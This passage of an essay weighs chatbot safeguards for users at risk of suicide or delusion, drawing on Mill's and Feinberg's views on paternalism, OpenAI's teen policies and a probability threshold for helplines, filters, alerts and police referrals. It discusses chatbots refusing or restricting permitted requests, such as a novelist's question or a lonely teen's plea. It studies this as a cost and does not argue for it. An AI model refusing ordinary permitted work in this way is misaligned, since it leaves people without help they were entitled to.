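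Fewer refusals did not make the replies safe. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 63.9% of replies to the Reddit posts had at least one problem, most often too little attention to what the person had written. Telling the models that a post was about suicide made them engage more but did not reliably reduce these problems. Giving them a protocol written with clinicians reduced both the problems and the refusals. In *CR4T*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reduced both unsafe replies and refusals for teenagers, by rewriting them into age-appropriate guidance.

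A company can therefore avoid some of the loss of usefulness and autonomy by writing better replies, but not all of it, because some safeguards restrict people on purpose.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic case against restricting people for their own benefit. He argued that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but that the adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill excluded children from this principle.

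Mill discussed a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, and the fall is possible but not certain, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Mill made an exception if the man was a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a theory of such cases in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows interference with a dangerous choice only when the choice is not really voluntary, or when time is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides a voluntary choice because someone else thinks it is bad for the person who made it. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. Ignorance, pressure, delusion, drink and exhaustion can make a choice less voluntary, and he required more voluntariness when the harm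 would be grave and irreversible.

If a man in a manic episode asks a chatbot to help him move his savings tonight and it suggests waiting until he has slept, that is soft paternalism. It is hard paternalism if a company limits a disabled woman to an hour of ChatGPT a day because it considers her attachment to the chatbot unhealthy, even though she has thought about how she uses it and can explain why.

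Some safeguards protect people other than the user, so they are not paternalistic. When OpenAI withholds practical details about weapons, it is mostly protecting other people, which Mill would allow in principle. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses to tell a novelist how her character might die, she gives up some accuracy for the sake of strangers who might ask the same question for another reason. She may well accept that, but a company should not tell her the refusal is for her own good.

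### Can a company judge this from a chat?

Distress doesn't make every choice involuntary. A woman can cry all evening about her marriage and still make a sound decision to leave it. Her distress matters if it distorts that decision. A wish to die tonight calls for much more suspicion, because the wish can pass within hours and acting on it is irreversible.

The younger a user is, the less voluntary their choices are. A thirteen-year-old may not understand what a "viral challenge" could do to her, while a seventeen-year-old usually does. Dependence is harder to judge, since people also depend on those they love. It makes use less voluntary mainly when someone wants to stop and can't, or when the product has made them feel guilty about leaving.

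A chat is poor evidence of whether a user is vulnerable or able to make their own decisions. A psychiatrist can notice slurred speech, phone a relative or see the patient again the next day. Even so, under English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires professionals to presume that an adult can decide, and to assess capacity separately for each decision. A chatbot company sees only typed words, which may be fiction, a joke or a lie. It also has an interest in the result, since restricting a user may spare it a lawsuit and a longer conversation may earn it money.

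Feinberg's theory still permits the company to intervene briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. A chatbot can ask what is going on, or hold back a reply while it asks. This reasoning doesn't justify restricting someone for a month because a classifier once gave them a high score.

One could object that Mill and Feinberg were writing about the power of the state, whereas a chatbot company can't imprison anyone and may decline to help, just as a bookshop may refuse to stock a book. This objection works quite well for filters, since a user can usually ask elsewhere, though less well for someone with nobody else to talk to. It fails for alerts and police referrals, because these go beyond declining to help and change what happens in the user's home.

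### How OpenAI ranks safety, freedom and privacy

On September 16, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. For adults, it stresses privacy and freedom, under the internal slogan "Treat our adult users like adults". Altman wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

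Adults can also lose privacy in the most serious cases, since Altman allowed for human review of threats to someone's life. Because OpenAI gives priority to protecting teenagers, it also treats users of uncertain age as minors and may ask for identity documents. Altman called this a privacy compromise but a "worthy tradeoff", although the adults who make it get little of the benefit.

Some critics think the protection is too weak. After the tests in which alerts to parents failed to arrive, Fowler argued that OpenAI should restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems. In *Age verification and parental controls coming to ChatGPT to protect teens* (2025), Malwarebytes asks how the plan would protect adults such as Allen Brooks, who spent about three weeks in a delusional spiral. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification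 Headache*, barely a month after the post Altman said he was satisfied with how ChatGPT handled "serious mental health issues" and announced a more humanlike version, to be followed by erotica for verified adults.

Others object to the restrictions themselves, or to the way OpenAI would impose them. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, J (2025) warns that a lonely teenager who gets a flat refusal may look for comfort in riskier parts of the internet. J, a former head of youth policy at Meta who now advises companies, also disputes that safety and privacy must conflict. For example, a phone could estimate its owner's age without sending the underlying data to the company, or a cryptographic proof could confirm that a user is over 18 without revealing anything else.

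J is right that better technology could remove much of the conflict over age checks. It can't do the same for alerts to parents, because an alert is only useful if somebody learns about the danger. Malwarebytes makes the more damaging criticism. Age is a reasonable guide to how voluntary a choice is, but Brooks was an adult and couldn't tell what was real. A ranking by age gives someone like him the most freedom, even though the argument for freedom is weakest in his case.

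### When is the risk high enough to act?

A company can't wait until it is certain, so it needs to decide how probable a danger must be before it acts. Rearranging the comparison used earlier for withholding dangerous details gives a threshold for any safeguard. Let *p* be the probability that a user is really at risk. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if they are, and *C* the cost of acting if they aren't. Acting does more good than harm on average when

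*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit is 20 times the loss in usefulness and autonomy, the company should act whenever the probability exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If the two are equal, it should act only above 50%.

The table applies this to four measures. Nobody has measured the ratios, so they are rough judgments. The last two columns assume the company knows only that a classifier flagged the user, and they use two of the precision figures worked out earlier for a suicide classifier.

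| Measure | Assumed *B* ÷ *C* | Threshold | If 12% of flags are correct | If 57% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 100 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Stricter filter for a few days | 20 | 4.8% | Act | Act |
| Alert to a relative | 3 | 25% | Don't act | Act |
| Police referral over worrying messages | 0.25 | 80% | Don't act | Don't act |

Few people call the helpline, but reading a number they don't need takes only a moment. A filter is a greater burden because it may block answers the user had good reason to want. An alert can prompt a relative to visit, but a mistaken alert can't be taken back. Sending the police has the lowest ratio of benefit to harm because a visit can injure or traumatise someone who was never in danger, and its benefit to people at risk is uncertain. If a suicide attempt has already begun, the benefit of sending help is enormous and the ratio is far higher.

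The company can't use one threshold for all four. If it used 4.8% for everything, it would refer every user in the 12% column to the police, and 88 of every 100 of those referrals would be for someone not at risk. If it used 80% for everything, none of those users would see a helpline number, including the 1.35 million at risk in the earlier example of a billion users.

Before doing anything drastic, the chatbot can ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts. Suppose half of the people at risk say yes, and 2% of the others do, perhaps as a joke. Among users with a 12% chance of being at risk, a yes raises the probability to 77%. Under these assumptions, that justifies an alert but not calling the police. A no lowers the probability only to 6.5%, because half of the people at risk also say no, so the filter should stay on for now. Asking barely burdens the user and separates those at risk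 from the others far better than the flag did.

Safeguards can also do more harm when repeated. The person in Ajmani and colleagues' survey who kept getting the helpline number probably didn't mind the first time. If the tenth message does ten times as much harm as the first and no more good, the threshold for sending it rises from 1% to 9%. A service could show the number once and then try something else, while keeping the number easy to find.

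### What the rule leaves out

The rule weighs benefits against harms, but some rights shouldn't be part of that calculation. Suppose a company calculated that secretly sending every flagged conversation to the user's family would save more lives than it ruined. Most people would still think it wrong to out a gay teenager to a violent father. A right to privacy or to a hearing is worth little if a company may set it aside whenever the benefits outweigh the harms on average. Such rights can have exceptions, such as when a suicide attempt is already under way, but the company should define and publish them beforehand.

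The rule also assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for a burden on another. That is easier to accept when everyone has a similar chance of being either person. Most users could reasonably agree to an occasional unneeded helpline message, since any of them might be in danger one day. But a novelist who writes about despair may be wrongly flagged every week for years by a safeguard that mostly benefits other people. The company owes her a quick way to correct the mistake, and she should not have to correct it again the following week.

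A company may also weigh costs differently from its users, since a death may cost it heavily in court and a needless refusal costs it very little. This gives it a reason to set the threshold too low for cheap measures, such as refusals, and too high for expensive ones, such as a counsellor on duty all night. Someone outside the company should therefore help set the ratios, after consulting people including those whom the safeguards have wrongly restricted.

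The ratios are value judgments as much as facts. Someone who thinks an alert to a relative does ten times as much good as harm would set its threshold at 9% and send one for every user in the 12% column. The rule can't settle that dispute, but both sides can use it to see that they disagree about the ratio.

### Choosing protection or having it imposed

A company can also lower the cost by letting people decide for themselves. ChatGPT uses three arrangements.

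| | Opt-in | Default with opt-out | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in ChatGPT | Trusted Contact for adults | Teen protections for an adult whom the system takes for a minor | The sensitive-content filter for teenagers |
| How to avoid it | Do nothing | Prove one's age | No way while the account counts as a teenager's |
| Who goes without protection | Everyone who never signs up | Everyone who opts out | Only those the system misses |
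| Who pays needlessly | Very few people | Those who can't or won't opt out | Everyone covered who doesn't need it |

Opt-in protection respects choice best, and it fits Feinberg's theory well. A man who names his sister as an emergency contact while he is well makes a voluntary decision about a time when his decisions may not be voluntary. But people in the most danger may never sign up. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, many respondents had turned to a chatbot because they feared judgment or didn't want to be a burden. They are unlikely to name a relative to be alerted when they are in crisis.

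Alerts to a named contact may reach few of the people at risk. If 1% of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users assumed to be at risk each week had named a contact, alerts could help at most 15,000 of them. If people at risk were half as likely as others to sign up, the maximum would be 7,500.

A default reaches far more people, because most users leave settings alone. If one in ten opted out, 1.35 million of those at risk would still have the protection. But users who leave a setting alone haven't necessarily agreed to it, so defaults suit measures that do little harm if the user never notices them, such as an offer to talk to a counsellor. They don't suit alerts to relatives, because the company doesn't know whom to contact and shouldn't guess.

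An opt-out also has to be usable. In practice, adults can't opt out of the default if their accounts aren't eligible for OpenAI's age check or if they refuse to send a selfie.

Mandatory safeguards are easiest to defend when they restrict the company. Users would lose nothing of value if companion apps were banned from making them feel guilty for leaving. A mandatory filter on what users may read or write needs a stronger reason, such as that the user is a young child who can't judge the danger, or that the information could lead to someone's death.

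A service could also ask every user and require an answer, which falls between making a feature opt-in and turning it on by default. ChatGPT could ask each adult once whether they want to name a contact, with "no" as easy to choose as "yes". Users would learn about the feature without opening the settings, and it would be on only for those who agreed, though some of the people most at risk would still say no.

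The week before a user turns 18 would be a good time for ChatGPT to ask which protections they want to keep. Once ChatGPT treats someone as an adult, the compulsory teen protections end, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes extra safety settings as optional for adults. A girl recovering from an eating disorder could lose a filter she wasn't allowed to remove and be left with optional settings she has never seen. If ChatGPT asked her beforehand, she could keep the limits on dieting content and drop the rest.

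People who opt in might also want protection against opting out during a crisis. OpenAI lets users remove a trusted contact at any time, so a man who has decided to end his life can first remove his sister as his contact. He could choose in advance to have any removal take effect only after a day. The delay would restrain him briefly, as Mill's passer-by does when he holds a man back from an unsafe bridge, but he would have agreed to it beforehand. It would be dangerous if his sister had become a threat to him, so he would need a way to tell a human reviewer and have her removed immediately.
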